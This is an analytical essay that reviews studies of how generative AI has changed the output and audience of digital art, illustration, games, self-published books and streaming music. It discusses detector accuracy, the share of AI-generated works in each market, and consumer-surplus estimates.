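Zhou and Lee, in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), studied whether AI changes what individual artists make, which marketplace totals don't show. They followed more than 50,000 users of a large art-sharing site, about 5,800 of whom adopted image generators. They identified adopters from tags such as "Midjourney" and posts in AI art groups, then compared them with artists who hadn't adopted the tools.

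People who adopted AI tools posted about seven extra works in the month they started and 15 extra the next month. The increase later shrank, and output rose by about 25% over the whole period. The share of views that led another user to mark a work as a favourite also rose, from about 2% before adoption to about 3% after six months. This could partly reflect a change of audience, if the works attracted more people who enjoy AI art.

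To measure novelty, Zhou and Lee had one model describe what each picture showed, turned the descriptions into embeddings and compared each with all earlier works. They used a different model for visual style. Average novelty fell for both subject and style. Peak novelty, based on the largest distances, fell for style but rose for subjects, though the rise was only marginally significant. AI adopters were therefore trying some more unusual subjects in an increasingly similar look.

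As with books and songs, making more works can raise the best even as the average falls. Suppose the novelty of an artist's pictures follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most novel of ten pictures will score about 1.54 on average. If the artist adopts AI and makes 20 pictures whose average is 0.2 lower, the most novel will score about 1.67. If the average drops by more than about 0.33, the most novel of the 20 will score lower than the most novel of the original ten.

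In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) tested this explanation on 31,076 digital artists between August 2021 and December 2023. They treated the subject of each picture as a point in space and drew the tightest boundary around all the points, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. The pictures on the boundary were the most novel. They then compared the boundary for AI users with the one for similar artists who didn't use AI.

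AI users made about 2.2% more of these boundary pictures. When the researchers adjusted for the number of works each group made, AI users had about 2.1% fewer. The gain therefore came entirely from making more pictures, each of which was less likely to be novel. The researchers found no sign that working with a model gave artists better ideas.

A gain of 2.2% is small for a technology that lets people produce pictures in seconds. It came only after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, which users could modify and retrain for unusual subjects. Midjourney, which came out earlier and couldn't be modified by users, made no immediate difference.

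Among AI users, novel work was spread across more people after image generators came out. The most prolific tenth of contributors made almost 35% of this group's boundary pictures before then, but the top tenth's share fell to about 23% by the end of 2023. Among other artists, it stayed above 30%.

Zhou and colleagues point out that their artists are mostly hobbyists, and that a picture at the boundary may be strange but not good. Their method also misses valuable combinations of familiar things. Picasso's mix of Western and African art, for example, might fall well inside the boundary.

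### Illustrators who don't use AI

Both art-site studies are about people who chose to adopt AI, and they may have differed from other artists in ways that no comparison can fully correct for. On Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, hardly any existing artists adopted it. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied all 10.5 million illustrations and comics posted there between April 2021 and March 2023. The NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style, launched in October 2022. Within weeks, about 22% of new illustrations were made with AI. The share was only 4% for new comics, because the generator couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes the same between panels.

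Fewer than 0.5% of the artists already on the site turned mainly to AI. Newcomers made most of the AI images, and illustrators among them uploaded about 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

Kim and colleagues used comic artists as the control group and found that established illustrators uploaded about 10% fewer posts after the launch. Those who linked to shops or paid subscriptions uploaded about 14% fewer, and the most prolific 1% about 15% fewer. The less prolific half uploaded about 7% more, perhaps because some used AI for sketches without saying so. Studies that follow only popular artists have found declines of 21% to 38%, which probably overstate the effect on artists in general.

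If all non-AI illustration fell by 10% and AI images then made up 22% of uploads, total output would be about 15% higher than without AI. This estimate is rough because it ignores any effect on human newcomers, but it suggests that supply grew much less on Pixiv than on the stock-image platform.

Attention fell much further than output. Illustrations received roughly 30% fewer bookmarks than they would have had they followed the same trend as comics. The loss was bigger for artists who drew characters from the games and series that AI users favoured. Uploads also fell more among these artists, but that difference could be due to chance.

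The artists who faced the most AI competition started drawing characters from a wider range of series and used fewer of the tags that were popular with AI users. As on the stock-image platform, human work seems to have become more varied where AI work was concentrated. But the study covers only the six months after the launch, and comic artists would be a much worse control group for a later generator that could keep characters consistent.

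### Video

Researchers know much less about video. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) cites studies finding that more and more video creators use AI tools, but this doesn't show how much of what people watch is AI-generated. A creator might use AI only to write subtitles, while a few automated accounts could post thousands of fully generated clips.

The share of AI-generated content is also harder to measure in short-video feeds than in a shop. TikTok shows each user a different selection, so a count from one account describes only that account. A reliable figure would need a random sample of the clips that many users saw. Mistakes in identifying AI clips also become more likely as the video gets better. No video study comparable to the ones on images shows whether AI clips replace human ones.

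### Games

Games are easier to count because Valve, which runs the computer game store Steam, has required developers to disclose AI-generated content since January 2024. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* lists disclosures for 1.3% of games released in 2023, 20.1% for 2025 and 41.0% for 2026 so far. The share reached 49.9% in October 2026, according to CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026). Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026) reports that it was about 53% in November, or 2,790 of 5,253 new games. More games came out on Steam that month than in all of 2016.

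In *Three years of AI on Steam*, the blogger fragwyz checked all 53,597 games that Steam's search listed between July 2023 and July 2026 for AI disclosures. Monthly releases without a disclosure rose from about 1,030 to 1,320, while those with one rose from about 13 to 530, so games that disclosed AI made up nearly two thirds of the growth. The blogger expected such games to reach half of all releases in 2027 or 2028, but they reached that share in late 2026. These counts have no control group, so they can't show how many of the games would exist without AI.

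A disclosure can mean anything from a single generated painting to a game made almost entirely by a model, so these figures mix AI-assisted with AI-generated work. They also miss some uses of AI, because Valve now requires disclosure only for AI content that ships with the game and not for tools used during development, according to *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026). In November, 2,463 games had no disclosure, almost twice the monthly number that fragwyz counted in mid-2026. Coding assistants could explain part of this increase without appearing in these figures.

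Most of these games never have more than ten people playing at once, according to GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*. Fragwyz estimated that 28% of the games get no reviews and that the top 1% earn about 94% of the revenue. Games that disclosed using AI made up about a third of launches by mid-2026 but only 10% to 27% of estimated sales. They were about 55% as likely as other games released in the same month to reach 100 reviews, which corresponds to roughly 3,000 sales, and this ratio hadn't improved in two years.

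The AI disclosure label may reduce sales. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026) found more complaints about AI in the negative reviews of games with a disclosure than in those of comparable games without one, so the 55% can't be read as a measure of quality alone. Failed games were also more likely to have used AI only for art, while successful games were three times as likely to have used it for voices or translation. But developers with enough money to record or translate dialogue probably had better chances anyway.

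Even at 55% of other games' success rate, the 530 games a month that disclosed AI should produce as many modest successes as about 290 other games would, or 18% of the total. This is how the random long tail should work when most new releases fail. But players have limited time, so some of those successes probably took sales from other games, and fragwyz's counts can't show how many.

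## Has AI produced more books that people read?

As with games, most new books that contain AI text attract few readers. Researchers can learn more about books, though, because Amazon shows how many readers have rated each one. Reimers and Waldfogel counted the new English-language ebooks in all 30 of Amazon's categories. Authors and publishers released about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, monthly releases grew ninefold for travel books, sevenfold for sports and fivefold for self-help. Romance releases tripled, but general fiction releases grew by only about 30%.

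A few people released books faster than almost anyone could write them. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel followed every book in eight small subcategories, such as US travel and mysteries with women detectives. The tenth most prolific author released about 20 books a year from 2015 to 2022 and more than 100 in 2025. Another author had 456 titles with 37 ratings in total.

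### Which books contain AI text?

Amazon requires authors to disclose to the company when a book is AI-generated, but it doesn't pass this on to customers, so researchers have to work it out from the text. Reimers and Waldfogel took 1,000 words from the free preview of each of 48,193 randomly chosen books and ran them through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text a model wrote. They counted a book as an AI book if Pangram found any AI text in the preview. Pangram classified about 5% of the previews as mixed and the rest as entirely human or entirely AI.

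The AI share was close to zero before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the program seldom mistakes human prose for AI. The share averaged 23% in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. Excluding AI books leaves about 1.35 million books in 2023, 1.22 million in 2024 and 1.45 million in 2025, compared with 1.29 million books of all kinds in 2022. Nearly all the growth therefore came from AI books.

### How much do people use them?

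The main measure of use is again each book's number of ratings, adjusted for the book's age. In the May revision, Reimers and Waldfogel projected ratings to six years after release instead of five. They assigned unrated books a small expected number of ratings, based on how many similar books received their first ratings over two months.

AI books had 61% fewer projected ratings than other books from the same category and month. They averaged 4.22 stars, compared with 4.46 for other books, although they cost about half as much. AI books also had worse sales ranks, which don't depend on ratings, so the gap in the number of ratings probably can't be fully explained by their readers being less likely to leave one.

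As AI books multiplied, the typical new book attracted fewer readers. If one category's releases doubled relative to the others, its typical new book had about 35% fewer ratings. But a book at any given rank below about 600 had more than twice as many ratings, because more books were competing for that place.

In January, Reimers and Waldfogel found no improvement in the 100 most-used books in each category and month, but did find improvement in the next thousand. In the May revision, they grouped the ranks in sets of 200 and found no clear change in the top 200.

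The January version also estimates that half of the books ranked 100th sell at least 686 copies in their first five years, including loans through Amazon's subscription service. For books ranked 1,000th, the figure is 57. The improvement is therefore mostly among books with dozens or hundreds of readers, though a few at these ranks sell far more.

### More draws from a worse distribution

*The Economics of Book Slop*, a podcast episode by Justified Posteriors, describes the idea behind this as lots of "shots on goal". Cheap books may be worse on average, but some will still be good if there are enough of them. This is the random long tail, except that the technology also changes the quality of each attempt.

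How much the extra attempts help depends on how much worse they are. The first row of the table has 1,000 books whose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the second row, AI triples the number of books and lowers the average to −0.3. In the third, AI adds 2,000 books to the original 1,000, and the added books average −1 and vary half as much.

| Books released | Average | Best | 100th-best | 900th-best |
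|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, average 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 1.28 | −1.28 |
| 3,000, average −0.3 | −0.3 | 3.2 | 1.54 | 0.22 |
| The original 1,000 plus 2,000 weaker, more uniform ones | −0.67 | 3.2 | 1.28 | −0.41 |

In the second row, the best book is about as good as before, because the extra attempts almost exactly make up for the lower average. The 100th-best book improves from 1.28 to 1.54, and would get worse only if the average fell by more than about 0.55.

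In the third row, nothing changes near the top, because hardly any of the added books are good enough to get there. Further down, readers get a much better choice of books. The third row is closer to what happened on Amazon, although the market may be moving toward the second. AI books were absent from the most-used group in 2023, but by 2025 more of them had reached the higher levels of use.

### Is it the tool or the author?

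AI books may do badly because AI writes worse books, or because weaker authors are more likely to use it. Reimers and Waldfogel separated these explanations by comparing books by the same author in the eight subcategories. More than 40% of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by returning authors. More successful returning authors used AI less.

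In 2025, AI books in these subcategories had about 78% fewer projected ratings than other books. But when the same author released both kinds, the AI books had only about 29% fewer, so most of the gap comes from differences between authors who use AI and those who don't. Even the 29% gap may not be entirely due to AI, since authors may save their best ideas for books they write themselves.

The overall gap narrowed from 89% in 2023 to 78% in 2025. For books by the same author, it narrowed from about 35% to 29%, which Reimers and Waldfogel attribute to better technology. That seems too confident, because the same-author change is well within the margin of error and almost disappears once they adjust for how many AI books the author had already released. Most of the overall gap's narrowing more likely happened because better authors started using AI.

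### What are the extra books worth?

Reimers and Waldfogel have revised their estimate of the gain in consumer surplus several times.

| Version | What it compares | Gain in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | A catalogue made the way books were made in 2023–2025 with one made the way they were in 2020–2022 | 21% at the actual number of releases, 24% if output doubled, 53% if it tripled |
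| NBER summary, May 2026 | The same | About 5% at the actual number, about 10% if output tripled |
| Revision, May 2026 | All of one year's new books with only those that contain no AI text | 0.4% for 2023, 3.3% for 2024, 7.2% for 2025 |
| Current abstract | AI books with none | "only modestly" |

The January abstract's "a quarter to a half" refers to the cases where output doubles or triples. Those predictions are for a distant future in which authors have replaced the whole catalogue at the new rate. If the number of recent books had not increased, their lower quality would have reduced surplus by 13%.

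*How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), NBER's summary of the paper, gives the same 13% loss but much smaller gains. Tripling the number of equally good books raises surplus by about 76% in the January figures and by about 26% in the summary. The estimated value of an additional book must therefore have dropped, but the summary doesn't explain why.

In January, Reimers and Waldfogel compared two periods and attributed every difference between them to AI, including an increase in books with no detectable AI text from 3.6 million to about 4 million. For the May revision, they had a direct measure of AI text, so they could instead remove the AI books from each year and calculate how much readers would lose.

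Their model has a number, σ, for how easily one book replaces another. If σ is close to 1, readers hardly care which book they get, so an extra one is worth little. When books are a small part of what people do with their time, the model's result comes down to a short formula, where a is the AI books' share of all use:

gain ≈ (1 / (1 − a))^(1 − σ) − 1

Reimers and Waldfogel set σ at 0.443, based on their earlier work on Amazon. Their gains imply that AI books received about 1% of the use of new books in 2023, 6% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. AI books made up 53% of the titles in 2025, so an average AI book got about an eighth as much use as another book. If they had been equally popular, the 2025 gain would have been about 52% instead of 7.2%. The 2025 gain would be 9.8% with a σ of 0.25 and 3.2% with a σ of 0.75.

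This method can't show a loss, because taking books away never makes readers in the model better off. Like the estimates for recorded music, it leaves out search time. It also assumes that the other books would have been the same without AI, so the estimate is too high if competition from AI stopped people from writing good books.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who had published their first book between 2010 and 2022 kept up their usual pace until mid-2023, then released more. The paper's current abstract adds that their output of non-AI books stayed stable. Illustrators and stock photographers, by contrast, cut back when AI images arrived. One possible reason is that AI images competed directly with theirs, while most AI books were travel guides and the like by newcomers whom few people read. But authors might keep writing while earning less from each book.

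### Did other authors lose sales?

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the earnings of a random sample of self-published genre fiction, such as romance, crime and fantasy, released between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five biggest publishers gave them daily Amazon sales up to June 2026. They ran the full text of all 14,419 books through Pangram, an AI detector, and sorted them by how much of the text it flagged as AI-generated.

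| Text flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These shares cover pre-orders and each book's first three months on sale. The books with the most AI text made up only 10% of the top 5% of books by early sales. The pattern also holds when the cutoff is raised from 25% to 50%, with AI books making up 15% of titles and 7.9% of sales.

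Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the books with the most AI text sold about half as many copies per title as those with none, while the data of Reimers and Waldfogel imply an eightfold gap. Much of the difference comes from the samples. Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books that never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million, which removed most of the books that nobody buys. They also compared self-published authors with one another, while Reimers and Waldfogel included the big publishers' bestsellers.

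AI books' share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. A few made a lot of money. One sold 80,431 copies for $643,000 within a year, before Amazon's cut, and eight titles under one author name brought in $1.7 million. Some authors relied on volume. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an author known as "Coral Hart" who reportedly released more than 200 romances under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per book.

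Chakrabarty and colleagues call the effect on everyone else "dilution", which has become an important argument in copyright lawsuits over AI training. They report that the catalogue of released books grew 38.3-fold from the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. The number of books that sold in a quarter grew 19.2-fold and revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half.

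These ratios are misleading, because the sample contains only books published since January 2023. The catalogue held at most three months of books in the first quarter and more than three years of books in the last, so it would have grown 13-fold even at a constant release rate.

Revenue per book would also have fallen without any AI. For example, authors might release 100 books every quarter, each earning $100 in its first quarter and $10 in every later one. Revenue per book would then fall from $100 in the first quarter to about $17 in the thirteenth, when 1,300 books would earn a total of $22,000, although no author would be doing any worse.

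A better test compares what books earned over the same period after release. Revenue per selling book in the first three months was lower for books released in 2025 than for those released in 2023 in six of the eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven genres and rose only in fantasy and horror, by 35%. AI had reached that genre last and spread least there. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as a sign that AI, not a general slump, caused the losses elsewhere.

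This evidence is suggestive, but it rests heavily on one genre, fantasy, which could have become more popular for other reasons. Revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell, so the result depends on which years are compared. The data also start in 2023, so they can't show whether earnings per book were already falling before then.

Successful authors may also have moved from the group without AI text to the group with it. Suppose eight authors earn $1,000 a book and two earn $5,000, an average of $1,800. If the two high earners start using AI for a few passages, the average for books with no AI text drops to $1,000, although no author earns less. Reimers and Waldfogel find that successful authors use AI less, which makes this shift less likely to explain the whole fall.

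The detector's errors could also put books in the wrong group. In a test on 566,745 texts, Pangram wrongly flagged only about 0.04% of the human ones. But it checks a novel in many short passages, and a single flag is enough to take a book out of the group with no AI text. At that rate, about one in ten wholly human novels of 250 passages would get at least one false flag, so some of the books classed as having a little AI text may have none. A wholly human novel is much less likely to end up in the group with more than 25%, because dozens of its passages would have to be wrongly flagged.

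Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places in their sample in the genres and months with the fewest AI books, but only 63% in those with the most. Some of that drop would happen even if AI books were no more likely than other books to reach the top. The drop doesn't show that people bought fewer human-written books in total.

Both studies found that AI books are a large share of new titles and a much smaller share of what people read, but that the smaller share is growing and includes some successes. Both also found authors releasing more books. Of the 385 authors in the second study who published another AI book after their first, 287 had increased their monthly output, though people who keep using a tool are probably those it helps most.

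Their findings about other authors are also compatible, because Reimers and Waldfogel counted the books that established authors released, while Chakrabarty and colleagues measured what each book earned. If an author's books each earn 20% less and she releases 25% more of them, her income stays the same and her readers have more to choose from, but she does more work. The evidence that AI caused the fall in earnings is much weaker than the evidence that it caused the rise in releases.

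### Rare phrases from existing books

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether successful AI books borrow more of their wording than other books do. They measured how much of each book's text consisted of phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. One such phrase, from an AI book, is "The question circled his mind like a vulture".

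Among the 200 top-earning books of each kind, the share of this language was 41.6% in AI books and 37.2% in books with no AI text. The gap was wider among the top 50, at 45.0% against 37.7%. In 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes, the share was 19.1%. AI books that earned ten times as much had about 7.6 percentage points more of this language. Books with no AI text showed no clear link between this language and earnings, although the difference between the two kinds of book in this respect could be due to chance.

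This suggests that AI bestsellers are less original in their wording, but not that they copied anyone, because the measure adds up small matches with many books and can't trace a passage to one source. Human genre writers also reuse a great deal of wording, and the gap between them and the prizewinners is about four times the gap between them and AI. Some of the matches could be with other AI books, if the Google Books collection includes recent ones, since models often write the same things for different people.

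### Can AI write prose that readers prefer?

Readers' low opinion of AI books so far may reflect how people use the models more than what the models can do. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, compete with three AI models. Each had to write a passage of 200 to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Haruki Murakami, from a description of what happens in it. Judges saw pairs of passages without knowing which one AI had written.

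When the models had only written instructions and 20 sample passages, the expert judges, who were the same writers, preferred the human version in 82.7% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one at a time, and the experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time. The 131 ordinary readers preferred the AI versions in both cases.

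Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) report similar results with 516 ordinary readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. With the fine-tuned model, experts had an estimated 58% chance of choosing the AI passage for its quality, and ordinary readers had a 70% chance. The ordinary readers hardly agreed about which passages were better, so their preference was only a general leaning towards the AI passages. Both experiments used 28 experts and the same models and task, so they shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

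Fine-tuning a model and generating enough text for a novel cost $81 for a typical author, about 0.3% of what the human writers would have charged. That figure excludes the work of turning passages into a coherent book. The human writers were also imitating someone else's style and following a set plot, which isn't how they would write their best work. A 450-word passage is also too short to show whether a story holds together.

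Preferences may change over a longer read. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen readers of fiction compared professional and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts, about 25 to 30 pages, and preferred the professional ones. This doesn't overturn the earlier results, because translation is a different task and the models had no special training on one author's work. The automatic scoring methods all rated the AI versions higher, contrary to the readers' preference.

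Better AI prose is also harder to detect. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the passages the models wrote from instructions, but only 3% of those the fine-tuned model wrote. In 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an independent analysis found that it was largely AI-generated. An author who fine-tuned a model would be much less likely to get caught, although newer versions of the detector may do better.

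Both book studies would count such a novel as human. If many of these books sold well, the estimates of AI's share of sales would be too low, and the number of human books could be falling even though it looks steady. There were probably few of them in 2025. Amazon had about 1.79 million more new ebooks that year than in 2022, and the detector's results imply that about 1.62 million contained AI text. Undetected AI books and additional human books would therefore total fewer than 170,000, unless people wrote fewer books themselves than in 2022.

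## What has AI-generated music changed on streaming services?

AI songs can be as hard to recognise as AI books, but the French streaming service Deezer runs a detector on every track it receives and publishes the results. In January 2025, about 10% of the tracks it received each day were fully AI-generated. Pickr's *AI music goes crazy with nearly 50 percent of monthly uploads* reports that the share rose to 18% that spring and 44% a year later. By October 2026, nearly 90,000 AI tracks were arriving each day and made up more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). AI tracks drew only 1% to 3% of streams.

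| | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | 10% | about 90,000 |
| January 2026 | about 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | about 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | roughly 90,000 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For example, 75,000 tracks at 44% of uploads implies a total of about 170,000, of which the other 95,000 are presumably human. The January 2026 figures come from *44% of Music Uploads Are Now AI Slop* (giacomo.mov, 2026). Ingham (2026), in *The AI Music Streaming Flood*, did the same subtraction and concluded that AI tracks had added to human ones without displacing them. Total uploads grew by about 70% in fifteen months, and AI tracks made up nearly all of the growth.

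That is probably right, but the subtraction counts AI songs as human when the detector misses them, so human uploads could have fallen a little. Nobody knows how many songs people would have uploaded without AI. The number of new recordings had been growing for decades, so flat human uploads might mean that some musicians now generate songs instead of recording them. Few seem to have done so on Spotify, where Wu, Passananti and colleagues found about 36,000 artists who had switched entirely to AI, against 13.3 million who had never released an AI track.

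### Why the counts differ

Other counts of AI's share of new music range from about a tenth to nearly half.

| Count | What it covers | Share that is AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer, April 2026 | Daily uploads, fully AI-generated | 44% |
| Spotify, early November 2025 | One week's new tracks, using Deezer's labels | 40% to 46% |
| Apple Music, 2026 | Monthly uploads, fully AI-generated | about a third |
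| SubmitHub, July 2026 | Over a million new releases | 23.2% fully, 15.3% partly |
| SubmitHub's own site, 2026 | Tracks that musicians uploaded in a month | about 11% |

The Apple figure comes from Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, who also reports that these tracks get less than 0.5% of listening. The Spotify range comes from Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*. They couldn't find 60,000 of that week's approximately 500,000 tracks on Deezer, and the estimate depends on how those tracks are counted.

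*SubmitHub AI Music Detector Exposes Huge Disclosure Gap* (Houghton, 2026) reports that 38.5% of July's releases contained AI audio, according to SubmitHub, a company that helps musicians send songs to playlist makers and blogs. Deezer's figure of 44% counts only fully AI-generated tracks, and SubmitHub's comparable figure is 23.2%, about half as much. The two figures likely differ because the companies looked at different songs. At its April rate, Deezer receives about five million tracks a month, so the million songs SubmitHub checked would be only a fifth of them, and the result depends heavily on which songs were included.

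About 11% of the songs that musicians upload to SubmitHub score at least 85% likely to be AI (SubmitHub, 2026). Musicians pay to have curators consider their songs there, and many curators refuse AI music, so someone who releases hundreds of generated tracks has little reason to use the site.

The detectors also work in different ways. Deezer's looks for traces that generators leave in the sound and, according to Michigan Public (2025), recognises only songs from certain generators. Wu's team tested an open-source version and found it 99.6% accurate on unaltered songs from Suno and Udio, the two leading services for generating full songs from short requests. They then altered 20 Suno songs, for instance by compressing the file or adding echo, and all 20 got past Deezer's own detector. Listeners would have noticed only one of the four kinds of alteration. Deezer told the researchers that it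 had seen little sign of people trying this.

SubmitHub says an outside party measured its detector at 99.4% accuracy. But when Wu's team sent eight AI songs to each of two distributors that use the company's technology, one flagged four and the other none. (Distributors are the firms that pass musicians' songs on to streaming services.)

Asking musicians doesn't solve the problem. Among artists whose songs SubmitHub flagged, 31% said they had used no AI. If the detector wrongly flags 0.6% of human songs, only about 1% of the songs it flags would be false alarms, so most of these artists were either lying or didn't know that something in their song, such as a sample, came from a generator. But the detector may be much less accurate on partly AI songs, where honest disagreement seems most likely.

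### Most tracks already had few listeners

Music was close to saturation before AI songs arrived in large numbers. Of the 253 million tracks that Luminate counted at the end of 2025, about 224 million, or 88%, had fewer than 1,000 plays that year. Ingham calculated that 55.3 million had none. AI can explain only a small part of this. Wu and colleagues estimate that AI tracks make up 5.1% of Spotify's catalogue, so even if nobody had played any of them, they would account for about 6% of the tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays.

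However, AI tracks get fewer plays than human ones. Wu and colleagues took a list of 185 million Spotify tracks and looked up those released since January 2024 on Deezer, which labels AI albums. This let them classify 40.7 million tracks as AI or human. About 93% of the AI tracks had fewer than 1,000 plays since release, the minimum for Spotify royalties, compared with 64% of the human ones. AI tracks are newer on average and have had less time to collect plays, so the researchers also counted plays of a fixed set of songs between January and May 2026.

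| Plays in five months | AI tracks | Human tracks |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| At least 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| At least 10 million | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

A human track was about twice as likely as an AI track to get 1,000 plays, ten times as likely to get 100,000 and a hundred times as likely to get 10 million. Only about 20 AI tracks reached 10 million plays.

People may like AI songs less, but they also have fewer chances to hear them. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which partly explains why they get only 1% to 3% of its streams. Spotify had no such rule when Wu's team collected the data, but AI tracks still made up only 1.2% of the 33 million tracks that Spotify's recommendations linked most closely together, far below their share of the catalogue. A recommendation system that learns from what people play will recommend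 little-played songs less often, so low listening and few recommendations can reinforce each other.

Streaming recommendations lead to AI tracks much more often from other AI tracks than from human ones. About 84% of the human tracks studied had no AI track among their recommendations, while nearly 40% of the recommendations from AI tracks were for other AI tracks. Wu's team simulated 500,000 listeners who each started with a popular human song and followed 20 recommendations at random. Only 4.4% of them heard any AI track, but after an AI track, the next song was also AI 39% of the time.

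In August 2026 Spotify announced that it would label artists with invented identities as "AI Personas" and leave them out of recommendations unless a user already follows such artists. Listening figures after that date will reflect taste even less accurately. Spotify still welcomes a bigger catalogue, which its co-chief executive Gustav Söderström told investors in April is good for the company because it makes recommendations more important. The company is also building a tool for fans to make AI remixes. Another executive, whom Ingham quotes, expects one song to become "10,000 songs, 100,000 songs".

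### Releasing songs in bulk

AI musicians, meaning anyone who has released at least one AI track, release about five tracks a month on average, compared with one for human musicians. One account had released more than 60,000 tracks. About 72% of AI musicians have released only AI music.

A small share of AI musicians releases most AI-generated tracks. Wu and colleagues classed the 2.7% of AI musicians who release at least 30 tracks a month as producers of "slop", a common term for low-effort AI material. By October 2025, this group was releasing more tracks than all other AI musicians combined. The researchers had no measure of song quality, so they did not class a careless musician who releases ten tracks a month as a slop producer.

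Many AI musicians also work in several genres. Human musicians mostly keep to one, but the most wide-ranging 1% of AI musicians each cover more than 12, and some cover as many as 57. Wu and colleagues call this "spray and pray" because it looks like an attempt to find a hit by trying many genres.

This is the random long tail at very low cost. A year's subscription to Suno costs about $100 and allows roughly 6,000 songs, and a distributor will release them all for $26 or less, for a total of about two cents a song. Wu's team estimates that AI tracks earned $13.4 million on Spotify between January and May 2026, or about $1.50 for each of the roughly nine million AI tracks in the data. Even if a bulk producer's songs earned a tenth of that, they would bring in 15 cents each, several times what they cost.

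Few producers earned close to the average. More than nine in ten AI tracks earned nothing, about three quarters of the rest earned less than $10, and only 1,632 earned more than $1,000. Most bulk producers had no revenue, and the researchers suspect that some of the most successful ones used bots to inflate their plays. Still, the arithmetic explains why people keep uploading songs that hardly anyone hears.

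Some AI-generated songs find an audience. Wu and colleagues counted a track as a hit if it got at least 6,000 plays a month, worth about $200 a year. In the latest month of their data, bulk producers released 1,772 hits and other AI musicians 6,703, while human musicians released about 72,000 a month in late 2025. AI therefore supplied roughly a tenth of the hits by this low standard, but more than 40% of new tracks. An AI track was about a seventh as likely as a human one to become a hit, and bulk producers' songs became hits less than a third as often as other AI songs.

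Distributors could limit the number of AI songs that reach streaming services, but they do little to. The researchers sent 88 AI songs to 11 distributors, which accepted 73. Five of the distributors had policies against AI music, but four of those approved every song they received. Wu and colleagues suggest charging per track, with higher fees for people who upload a lot. This would make bulk releases unprofitable while costing little for a musician who releases a song a month. At $1 per track, uploading 6,000 songs would cost $6,000 instead of $26.

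### Do AI songs drift towards pop and rock?

When a producer uploads AI-generated songs in dozens of genres, the songs may differ less than their labels suggest. Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias Beyond Borders* with about 73,000 generated tracks in styles from 79 countries. They built profiles of about 9,300 real artists and used a language model to turn each profile into a description of the music and lyrics. Four commercial generators, Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion, then made songs from these.

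The researchers turned the generated songs and the artists' real recordings into embeddings and measured the distance between the two sets. All four generators came closest to the real music for rich regions such as North America and were much further off for Africa and southern Asia. By one measure, Suno's distance was 6.6 for North America and 12.4 for sub-Saharan Africa. The generators imitated regional styles with a worldwide audience, such as K-pop, nearly as well as mainstream ones, but they did badly with soukous, a dance music from the Congo, and Australian pub rock. The likely reason is that developers could find more music online in some styles than in others, though they don't publish their training data.

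For the six regional genres with the worst scores, Solak and colleagues also measured how far the generated songs were from real pop and rock. In five of the six, Mureka's songs were closer to pop and rock than to the intended genre. The same was true of Suno's songs in opera and ghazal, a form of sung poetry from South Asia and the Middle East. Someone who asks for a ghazal and gets something like a pop ballad with ghazal lyrics may not notice, particularly if they don't know the genre.

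This is good evidence that these generators handled some traditions poorly in 2025, but not that they do so in general, because the six genres were the worst cases and the pull was strong in only two of the four generators. Newer versions may do better. The generators also worked from written descriptions, and words like "spiritual themes" leave out most of what makes a style distinctive. A musician who knows soukous could write a much more specific prompt or feed in a recording.

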